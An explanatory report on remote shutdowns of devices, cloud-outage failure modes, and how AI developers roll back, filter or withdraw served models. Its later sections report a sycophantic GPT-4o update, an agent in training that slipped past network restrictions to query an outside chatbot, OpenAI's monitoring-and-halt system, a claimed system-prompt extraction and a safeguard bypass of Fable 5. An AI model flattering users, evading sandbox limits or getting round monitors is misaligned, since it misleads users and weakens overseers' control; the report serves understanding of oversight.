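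Some people also depend on the product. Verizon reasonably worried about emergency calls, and a short delay gave customers time to find another phone, but the delay also left dangerous batteries in use over the holidays. When Verizon later blocked ordinary calls, it kept 911 available. Makers could decide in advance which functions must survive a shutdown.

The maker may also misuse the power, or use it for its own convenience. Nest ended a product that competed for its engineers' time, and customers had no say. Google's vague explanation for the Pixel 4a update also damaged trust, even though the danger was real. Owners who can't tell a safety limit from a push to buy a new phone have a good reason to turn off updates, and those who do will miss the next safety update. A full explanation at the time, with an independent regulator confirming the danger, would remove much of that suspicion.

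### Someone else can use the channel

Attackers can use the same power if they gain control of it. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers used the management system of Viasat's KA-SAT network to disable tens of thousands of satellite internet modems. This cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the turbine maker Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating electricity.

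The attackers disabled the modems in bulk, but restoring service took far more work. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to its distributors over the following weeks. As in the CrowdStrike crash, damage done through a central channel could not easily be undone through the same channel.

Any channel that can replace a device's software can also stop the device from working, so a maker can't avoid this risk just by leaving out an "off" command. The maker can limit the damage by requiring several people to approve a shutdown and by capping the share of devices that can receive one each hour. A cap of 1% an hour would give staff time to notice an attack, and a legitimate shutdown would still finish in just over four days. Samsung allowed 30 days to distribute its update, so it could have used such a cap without missing its schedule.

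### What disablement depends on

A maker can disable a product remotely only if it still has a working channel to the device, the device accepts the command and the owner has not cut the connection. A second channel can help. Verizon, for example, blocked calls from Note 7 phones that had missed the disabling update. But an owner who refused updates and used the phone only on Wi-Fi could have avoided both measures.

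The method therefore works best on owners who aren't paying attention. Owners who object are the most likely to disconnect the device or install other software, and advance publicity about a shutdown gives them time to do so. An expiring licence is harder to escape, but only while the owner can't remove the licence check. The developer of an open-weight AI model usually has no way to reach downloaded copies and no control over the devices that run them.

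## What fails when local software depends on a remote service?

Cloud-tethered software relies on a remote server for some of its functions, so a server failure can make every local copy malfunction in the same way at once. The operator can usually fix them all by repairing the server.

Device owners often can't tell that the remote service is at fault. When Google's smart-home service failed in August 2026, some people restarted their speakers and routers or even factory-reset their devices. Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive* reports that in many cases this made no difference.

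But a server failure can also expose a defect in the local copies, and repairing the server leaves that defect in place.

### A bad response that crashed iPhone apps

On the evening of 6 May 2020, dozens of popular iPhone apps began crashing, including Spotify, TikTok, Pinterest and Venmo. They came from different companies, but all of them contained Facebook's software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code. Apps use it to let people log in with a Facebook account and to support Facebook advertising. The failure happened like this:

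1. The Facebook code inside an app contacted Facebook's server.
2. Facebook had changed what the server sent back.
3. The code could not handle the new response and crashed.
4. Because the code ran as part of the app, the whole app crashed too.

SiliconANGLE's *Facebook software change breaks popular iOS apps such as Spotify and TikTok* (2020) blamed an update to Facebook's software development kit. Bugsnag's *SDKs should not crash apps* (2020) gives a more convincing explanation, that the bug was already in the apps and a changed response from Facebook's servers triggered it. A new version of the kit reaches phones only through app updates, so it could hardly have broken so many apps at once.

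The apps crashed again two months later. Gizmodo Australia reported that the first errors appeared at 10:53 p.m. Pacific time on 9 July. Facebook confirmed to The Washington Times (2020) that a code change had triggered the crashes. It announced a fix several hours after acknowledging the problem, and made the fix on its own servers, so users had nothing to install.

In the meantime, people could open Spotify by putting the phone in airplane mode, and 9to5Mac suggested doing this to play music they had already downloaded. This worked because the Facebook code could handle getting no response. When the phone reconnected, the code received a bad response and Spotify crashed again.

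Facebook's repair in May stopped the crashes everywhere but left the defect in every app. By 23 June, Facebook had released a version of the kit that handled bad configuration data safely, but each developer had to build it into a new version of their app, and each user had to install that update. If, for example, 60% of developers had done this and 80% of their users had updated, only 48% of the copies of the apps would have been safe in July.

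### A check that kept Macs waiting

On 12 November 2020, Mac users around the world had trouble opening programs already on their computers. Before opening a program, a Mac may check with an Apple server that the developer's certificate is still valid. The digital rights group EFF explains that Apple can revoke a certificate if a developer distributes malware or someone steals the developer's signing key. Macs then block the program from opening.

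Apple had designed the check to let programs open when a Mac was offline. According to Daring Fireball (2020), the design did not account for a server that the Mac could reach but that never responded. *Apple's Gatekeeper Issues Might Have Slowed Down Your Mac Earlier* (Lawler, 2020) described icons bouncing for minutes while programs tried to start, and some programs failing to open.

The developer Jeff Johnson traced the problem to the certificate check. In a post quoted by The Next Web, he reported that blocking the connection to Apple's server or disconnecting from the internet fixed it.

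Lawler said the trouble lasted about half an hour. The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) says the server was down for several hours. The shorter figure may cover only the worst part.

A time limit on each check would reduce the delay. If someone opens 12 programs one after another while the server isn't responding, waiting 30 seconds for each check adds six minutes in total, while a one-second limit adds only 12 seconds. But a Mac on a slow connection might often skip the check. Saving the result of a recent successful check would help, because the Mac would not need to contact the server every time.

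Engineers who test for outages only by disconnecting the network would miss both Facebook's fault and Apple's. They also need to test how their software handles a server that accepts a connection and then sends nothing, and one that quickly sends an invalid response. Invalid responses also kept customers out of AWS's support site in 2025.

Apple promised to let users opt out of the online checks, but The Eclectic Light Company reported in March 2023 that the option was still unavailable.

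### Devices that lose their controls

A device can also work perfectly while its owner is unable to control it. During the 2017 S3 outage, Nest reported malfunctioning smart-home devices, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Storage Service Outage* (2017). The outage also affected Razer, which makes cloud-based software for gaming mice.

Eight Sleep sells a mattress topper called the Pod for nearly $2,000. The Pod heats or cools each side of the bed, and some versions also have a base that moves. During the DynamoDB outage of October 2025, owners could not change the temperature or position of their beds. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported one customer's complaint that their partner's side had set itself to 110°F (43°C) and would not turn down. Matteo Franceschetti, the company's chief executive, confirmed that the AWS outage had disrupted customers' sleep and apologised.

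The app could not control the bed without the cloud, even with the phone and bed in the same room. Within days, Eight Sleep began releasing Backup Mode, which connects the phone directly to the bed over Bluetooth.

Eight Sleep's Backup Mode turns on automatically only when a bed loses Wi-Fi for five minutes, though the company's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes it as automatic. In a cloud outage, staff have to enable it for the affected beds, so it still depends on someone at Eight Sleep noticing the outage, and presumably on a working connection between the company and its customers.

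Devices that store their instructions locally can still fail when a remote service goes down. The pet-feeder maker Petlibro had an outage that began on 11 August 2026. Its feeders store their schedules locally and should keep dispensing food without the server, but many owners reported missed meals, according to TechSpot's *Petlibro outage left some smart feeders offline and pets missing scheduled meals* (2026). Several were away from home and could not check whether their animals had eaten. Petlibro said it was investigating why some feeders had not worked as intended.

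### Failing open and failing closed

Designers have to decide what a product does when it can't get a valid response. A product that fails open carries on without the server, and one that fails closed stops. The better choice depends on what could go wrong in each case:

| Product | Failing open | Cost | Failing closed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated bed | Keeps heating to the last setting | The sleeper may overheat | Switches off | The sleeper may get cold |
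| Door lock | Accepts codes stored in the lock | A former tenant's cancelled code may still work | Refuses every code | A resident may be locked out |
| Safety check on programs | Opens programs unchecked | Malware may run | Blocks every program | People can't work |

A device can fail open by allowing local control, without leaving a door unlocked or continuing an old command indefinitely. If a bed has buttons on its side, the person lying in it can control it without the server, which is better than either option in the table. A lock can accept a physical key, and people inside should be able to get out regardless of the server's state.

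The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) acknowledges that it may be hard to design a safety check that is secure and also lets people keep working when the service fails.

Whether to fail open or closed depends on how many programs are malicious, how much damage they would do, and how much time is lost by blocking the rest. In an invented example, people try to open 10,000 programs during an outage. One is malware that would do $5,000 of damage, and blocking each of the others would cost its user $2 in lost time. Failing open, which lets every program run, would cost $5,000, while failing closed, which blocks them all, would cost about $20,000. If five programs were malicious instead of one, failing open would cost $25,000 and become the worse choice.

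If programs open whenever the server is unavailable, an attacker who wants to run malware has a reason to block the server first. One compromise is to keep accepting programs that passed a recent check while refusing unfamiliar ones. A recently checked program could still open if Apple revoked its certificate during the outage, but this gap is much smaller than the one left by skipping every check.

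Microsoft's Xbox consoles failed closed even though letting games run would have posed little danger. On the evening of 26 July 2026, a service that checks licences for shared and subscription games stopped responding. A bug in the consoles' own software then made other licence checks fail too, so people could not start games they had bought.

The Xbox outage even stopped some games on disc. Several days later, Microsoft could not yet explain why, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft still doesn't know why the Xbox outage stopped some physical games* (2026). The outage lasted about 15 hours according to GamingBolt's *Xbox Team is Working to Ensure Services Are More Resilient to Outages*, but more than a day according to Windows Central's *The Xbox CTO's transparency regarding Xbox's outage is refreshing*.

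A licence check mainly protects revenue. If it had let people play for one night when it could not reach the remote service, some might have played games they had not paid for. That seems a small loss compared with locking out paying customers.

Restoring the licence service let people play again, but the consoles still had the bug. Microsoft began releasing a software update on 10 August. Velasco (2026), in *Major Xbox Bug Fix Rolling Out This Week After Outage Chaos*, reported that the update would become compulsory on 17 August, 22 days after the outage began. Facebook could not force updates to the apps that contained its code.

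### Why symptoms can outlast the repair

Devices often save a server's response so that they don't have to request it again. If the response was bad, a device may keep using it after the operator has repaired the server. After the DynamoDB repair, customers' saved DNS records took up to 15 minutes to expire.

The delay depends on how long each saved response remains valid. Suppose every device replaces its copy after a fixed period *T*, and the devices do this at evenly spread times. At time *t* after the repair, the share still using the bad response is

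*1 − t/T*

If *T* is 24 hours, three-quarters of the devices still have the bad response six hours after the repair, and the average wait is 12 hours. If *T* is one hour, the average wait is 30 minutes. But a shorter *T* makes devices more likely to fail in an ordinary outage, because their good responses also expire sooner. Keeping the last good response as a fallback would avoid this trade-off.

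The formula assumes that the device runs long enough to fetch a replacement. If the device reads the saved response during startup and crashes, it may never fetch one. Someone may then have to reset the device or delete the saved data by hand. CrowdStrike's customers had the same problem with a file delivered from the cloud.

In two of these outages, problems continued after the central service was repaired. After Amazon declared its services back to normal on the evening of 20 October 2025, Eight Sleep reported that some devices and accounts were still affected, though they had recovered by the next day. Petlibro declared its service restored on a Wednesday evening, but on Thursday one owner's feeder was still offline, and another's had reconnected without returning to its schedule. Bad saved data could explain these problems, but neither company has publicly blamed it. A device might instead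 have failed to reconnect, or been waiting behind a backlog on the server.

### When the service never comes back

A central repair can't help if the maker has permanently closed the service. Bonnett (2026), in *The Big Problem With Smart Home Devices That Depend On Cloud Servers*, warns that a working device could become useless overnight. Nest deliberately closed the Revolv service, which made its devices useless, but a maker's bankruptcy can leave customers in the same position.

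The maker can prevent much of the loss with a final update that lets the device work over the owner's home network. It could also publish the instructions that the device and server exchange, so that someone else can run a replacement server. Both are much easier before the shutdown, because the update channel may close along with the service.

A product that already works locally during short outages is more likely to keep working through a permanent one. Tesla's *Connecting Your Powerwall With Limited Connectivity* explains that its home battery and app can communicate over a shared local network when the internet connection fails. Owners can still see the battery's charge and the flow of power, though some features may be unavailable.

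Even under local control, a device may stop receiving security fixes from its maker, and a lock or camera with a known flaw could then be dangerous to leave connected to the internet.

### AI products with a remote model

Many AI products have an app or machine on the customer's premises and a model on the developer's servers. An outage can make the model unavailable while the app or machine keeps running. The August 2026 failure of Google Home was partly of this kind, because its speakers rely on Google's servers to handle voice commands. Some devices gave no response at all to their owners' commands, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again*. With a spoken error message, owners would at least have known to use the wall switch.

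Eight Sleep has published more detail about which functions continue when the remote service is unavailable. Its Autopilot feature, which adjusts the bed during the night, depends on remote processing to detect sleep phases. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, includes the October 2025 failure, although the fault began in Amazon's database service and not in a model.

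In Backup Mode, Autopilot stops making adjustments because it can't reliably detect how the person is sleeping, and the bed doesn't turn on at the usual bedtime. The owner can still change the temperature, flatten the base and silence an alarm, but can't create a new one. The bed stores the night's data and sends it to the servers later, which delays the sleep report.

The table compares this with a coding assistant and a robot. The entries for those two describe a sensible design, but individual products may differ.

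| Product | What stops without the model | What can continue locally |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Sleep bed in Backup Mode | Automatic adjustments during the night | Manual heating and cooling, flattening the base, silencing alarms |
| Coding assistant | New suggestions and edits | Editing and testing by hand, and programs the assistant has already started |
| Robot | New plans and answers to spoken requests | Balance, collision detection, the emergency stop and possibly the current movement |

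Cutting off a model doesn't necessarily stop the actions it has already started. Suppose a coding assistant starts a program that deletes old files, and the developer then withdraws the model because it has been choosing the wrong files. The program can run without the model, so it keeps deleting files until it finishes or someone stops it. A robot that receives its instructions ten seconds at a time and moves at half a metre a second could travel another five metres after the model is cut off.

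The local software can limit this by requiring regular permission to continue. For instance, it could end any program the assistant had started if 30 seconds passed without a renewal from the developer's server. But a brief Wi-Fi failure would then also interrupt legitimate work, perhaps halfway through changing a set of files that have to match. A robot needs local planning even to stop, because it may need to put down a heavy box before it can safely switch off its motors.

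An app can instead switch to a smaller model stored on the device. This keeps more of the product working, but if the developer withdrew the remote model because of a dangerous fault, the smaller one may have the same fault. The developer would then have to update every device that holds a copy.

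## How does a developer correct an AI model that it serves itself?

When a developer serves a model itself, it can correct the model for all users at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, and the rollback took about a day. But a model that starts giving worse answers keeps running, so the developer may take days or weeks to notice the problem.

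### From the weights to the user

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the app sends it to the developer, which checks the person's account and any limits on it. The developer's software adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. Filters may then block the request. If they don't, a routing system chooses a server, which uses the model's weights to produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Filters may also check the answer before the user sees it.

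The developer can correct the model at any of the points below. The times for weights and servers come from real cases, and the others are rough estimates.

| Part | What the developer can change | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Return to an earlier version, or train a new one | About a day for GPT-4o's rollback; training usually takes much longer |
| Servers | Fix code, settings or routing | Under an hour in a simple case, two weeks in a difficult one |
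| System prompt | Add or reword instructions | Hours or less |
| Filters | Block more kinds of request or answer | Minutes to tighten a filter, longer to build one |
| Accounts | Limit or ban particular users | Minutes, once the developer knows which users |
| App | Change a default or release a new version | Minutes for a setting on the server, days if users must update |

The fastest corrections often leave the cause of the problem in place. A new system prompt can tell a model to flatter people less, but the tendency remains in the weights, and the model may not follow the instruction every time. A filter catches only what it can detect. Developers therefore tend to use prompts and filters to contain a problem while they prepare a slower repair.

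### A scale of responses

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, made an early proposal for how developers could respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They sorted the options into five groups:

1. Restrict particular users, either by blocking them or by keeping access open only to an approved list.
2. Limit how much people can use the model, for example by capping prompts per hour.
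3. Restrict what the model can do, for example by filtering its answers or limiting how far it can act on its own.
4. Restrict what people can use it for, for example by banning high-stakes uses or cutting its access to other software.
5. Shut it down, which can mean withdrawing it from the market, cutting the power to its servers or destroying it.

A developer can combine these measures. In one hypothetical case, a company discovers that political groups are using agents built on its model to destabilise a small country. The company brings back an hourly cap on prompts but exempts approved customers such as emergency services, which a full shutdown would have cut off. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the people responsible.

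The third group includes further training to remove a dangerous ability, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human ratings only steers a model away from dangerous answers. Someone who finds a way around the training may still be able to use the ability.

The proposal covers only models whose developer, or another company in the supply chain, still controls access. It treats the restrictions as largely unenforceable for open models.

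Developers have since adopted several of these measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes using training, isolation, blocking and monitoring together. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, reports that OpenAI looks for misuse across many accounts and offers its strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences only to vetted experts. OpenAI has also published a framework that matches its safety practices to rules in California and the EU.

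Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a model that could work on open-ended problems for long periods. Monitoring had revealed behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI later restored limited access.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even supported outright delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

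- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update. It finished on Friday.
- By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday 28 April, it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes a 29 April post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that all free users had the old version back and that paid users would follow.

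The fault came from training. In one stage, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new score and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

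OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and most of the results looked good. Its automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general behaviour, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. A small number of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial could hardly have exposed the fault, because it measured users' approval, and the fault probably came from giving that approval too much weight.

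Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the measurements were good. It later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification already had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, and says it will block a release over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

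A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator offered another explanation, that wording in the system prompt could have caused the flattery. Pliny claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences between the two versions. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday to reduce the flattery, so the versions would have differed whether or not the original wording was to blame.

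### Three bugs at once at Anthropic

Anthropic's models gave worse answers in August and September 2025 because of three faults in the systems that run them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's account.

The first fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. When it began on 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread requests over its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so the bad answers were concentrated in particular conversations. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message sent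 to a wrong server.

The second was a wrong setting, introduced on 25 August, on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to very unlikely tokens, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious error. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token and then picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic's software used a faster, approximate method to find these tokens, and the compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same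 prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

It took Anthropic weeks to sort this out, for several reasons:

- Its tests weren't sensitive enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass.
- Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported, so engineers couldn't easily find examples to study.
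- The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random.
- It had no good way of connecting complaints with recent changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately suspected a routine adjustment made that day.

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had deliberately given up part of the advantage an operator usually has in spotting faults. It relied partly on users to find them, and it thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

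Most of the damage from the routing fault probably came near the end. If traffic was steady and the share of misrouted requests averaged 8% from 29 August until the fix on 4 September, those six days accounted for about 71% of all requests misrouted during the 30-day fault. Anthropic could have prevented most of the bad answers by reacting quickly to the jump on 29 August, even if it had missed the fault for the first 24 days.

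Afterwards Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. But in spring 2026 Claude Code users complained for six weeks before Anthropic had fixed everything. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes caused the problems, which affected different users at different times and didn't involve the model's weights.

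One of these changes reduced how much the model reasoned by default, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. Another, according to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), came on 26 March and affected users who returned to a session after more than an hour away. The software was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, but it did so on every turn, so the model kept losing track of its earlier thinking.

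Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that many users suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening the model to save computing power, which the company denied. Tests of the model alone would probably have missed these faults, because they were not in the model. The last fix came on 20 April in a new version of Claude Code, which runs on the user's own computer, so some users presumably had to update it to get the full repair.

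### Most of the delay comes before the decision

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update to a good outage postmortem, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The timing was very different from that of an ordinary outage. On 9 July 2025, a faulty code change at OpenAI caused errors in one model for about 20 minutes and in ChatGPT's search for about 35, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Engineers quickly rolled it back. In another case, automated systems applied a backlog of outdated changes at once and took several models' servers out of use. OpenAI restored service in about half an hour. In both cases, it was clear that there was a problem because requests were failing.

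The faults in behaviour took much longer:

| Fault | Days before the first correction | Further days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | About 3 | About 2 |
| Anthropic's misrouted requests | 30 | 14 |
| Anthropic's stray characters | 8 | 0 |
| Anthropic's compiler bug | 10 | 8 |

Even these figures overstate how bad the later stage was. Anthropic corrected its routing on 4 September and spent the remaining two weeks extending the fix to every platform. OpenAI removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt on Sunday night, before the rollback began.

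Users would have had the flattering version of GPT-4o for about a day less if OpenAI had rolled it back in one hour instead of 24, and about two days less if the company had acted on Friday. OpenAI also had a warning before release from the testers who thought the model seemed off, and the delay came partly from waiting for stronger evidence. Acting on every such impression would also block some good updates, but that does little harm when the old version still works.

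### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of deciding to. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this. The system covers research jobs in which a model produces output, including jobs that train agents, test agents or process data.

The 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT or customers' requests. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI serves customers through a more centralised system that already has its own way to take a model offline.

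A second model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model in each job. If it finds a possible problem, it can alert staff or pause the job, depending on the risk. When a job is paused, Control Room marks it as stopped, and the servers refuse its next request for output. Because the servers enforce the halt, it works even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. There is a delay because the servers store each permission briefly instead of checking it every time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

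For research on its most advanced models, OpenAI made its halt system, Control Room, fail closed, so if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the models produce nothing until it is working again. That interruption is acceptable for a research job, but in a public service the same design would turn every fault in the halt system into an outage for all customers.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring system decides to stop the job. On 20 September, before the announcement, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, as 日本時事新聞 reports, but OpenAI did not stop the job for about another two and a half hours. A faster halt would have saved only whatever time staff spent stopping the job after they had decided to.

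The difference matters more when many agents work together. OpenAI has run 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem. If each acted once every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 9 million in two and a half hours.

### What a rollback does not undo

Rolling back a model changes its future answers, but it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent or undo what somebody did on bad advice. Engineers can usually remove faulty code that an agent added to a program, but by then other people may have built on it or released it to customers. A user may be able to cancel an unwanted purchase that an agent made, depending on the seller.

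The effects that a faulty version leaves in users' accounts are much like a replicated defect, because each user has to find and correct them. A record of every action and the model version that took it would let the developer send each user a list of what the faulty version did. Without that record, users have to search for themselves, and many won't know there is anything to look for.

This problem grows as agents do more without supervision. OpenAI's dots, for example, are always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. A check at that point can prevent harm that a later rollback couldn't reverse, as long as it doesn't share the model's fault.

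A fault can also persist through old conversations, because a chatbot normally reads the earlier messages in a conversation before it answers. Someone who returned to a chat from the last week of April 2025 would have had the restored GPT-4o, but it would still have read the earlier flattering replies and might have imitated them.

Cloud partners complicate corrections, because customers can also use Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. According to FAUN.dev, the routing repair on Bedrock was finished on 18 September 2025, two weeks after Anthropic first corrected the fault. The delay did little damage, since misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and the other two bugs didn't affect partners' platforms. But two weeks would be a long time with a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful about partners who have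 access to the weights and to make sure they adopt the same emergency procedures. A developer can at least write to a partner and hold it to a contract, which it can't do with everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

### People and agents that depend on the withdrawn version

A correction can do harm, because people build products and habits around a particular version. A company may have spent weeks adjusting its instructions to suit a new model, and those instructions may work badly with the old one. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o presumably also disappointed some of the trial users who had liked it.

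A full withdrawal, as in the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, is even more disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it can break customers' applications, which in some industries could lead to deaths. They suggest agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as a less capable model or a human operator, and writing the developer's right to restrict the model into its contracts. Withdrawing a model early also reduces the disruption. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either.

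Agents in the middle of a task need separate treatment. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database when the developer stops it, the company may be left with two incomplete databases. Letting the agent finish would avoid that, but would also keep a possibly faulty model running for longer. If the previous version takes over the task, it may misread the newer version's notes or act on mistakes in them.

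Whether the developer should stop an agent immediately or let it finish its task depends on the fault. If the agent is sending confidential files to strangers, the developer should stop it at once and accept the half-finished work. If it is merely too flattering in its progress reports, it can probably finish moving the records first. Agents could make either choice safer by saving their work at points where it is complete enough to leave, so that a person or another model can check it and continue.

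## What happened when an AI model was switched off for everyone?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer, three days after releasing them. The US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days and came back with a new filter.

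### From release to return

The two products share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Events then moved quickly:

- On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released both models.
- On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order made no exception for Anthropic's own employees. The company removed both models for everyone the same day.
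- On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back separately, soon afterwards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

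The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The first response O'Brien and colleagues list is restricting particular users, which works only if the developer knows which users to restrict. A chatbot account might include a payment card and a billing address, but neither shows citizenship. Bringing Mythos 5 back selectively was easier because Anthropic could work from a list of approved organisations, of which there were more than 100, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

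Anthropic described this as the recall of a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The recall took hours, whereas carmakers have spent more than a decade trying to replace Takata's airbags. A developer can evidently withdraw a model worldwide if it keeps the weights on servers that it or its partners control.

The shutdown was an easy test in one respect, because the complaint was about what people could get the model to do. Nobody reported that the model had acted on its own or tried to keep running, so the case provides little evidence about whether a model could be stopped if it had, for example, copied itself to someone else's computers.

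### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. The US News' *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised security concerns with senior officials before the order.

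The government had good reason to take any bypass seriously. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a complete bypass would have given anyone with an account those abilities.

Officials also distrusted the company's response, and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Relations were already poor because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance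 or autonomous warfare.

Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow. It found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration. Before Fable 5's release, testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

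Anthropic also complained that the order did not explain the danger in any detail and that, as of 12 June, it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. It argued that almost all new releases would stop if the government held every developer to the same standard and withdrew models over narrow bypasses, because nobody yet knows how to make safeguards perfect.

Many outside experts sided with Anthropic. Dozens of practitioners called the controls misguided in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The letter, quoted in SC Media, describes models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. People who defend computer systems had a stake in the outcome because they wanted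 the models back for their own work, but they are also well placed to judge whether a tool gives attackers something new.

Anthropic later reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards and agreed that both the old and new ones were extraordinarily strong. This is striking support because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, but the claim comes from Anthropic's announcement, not from CAISI.

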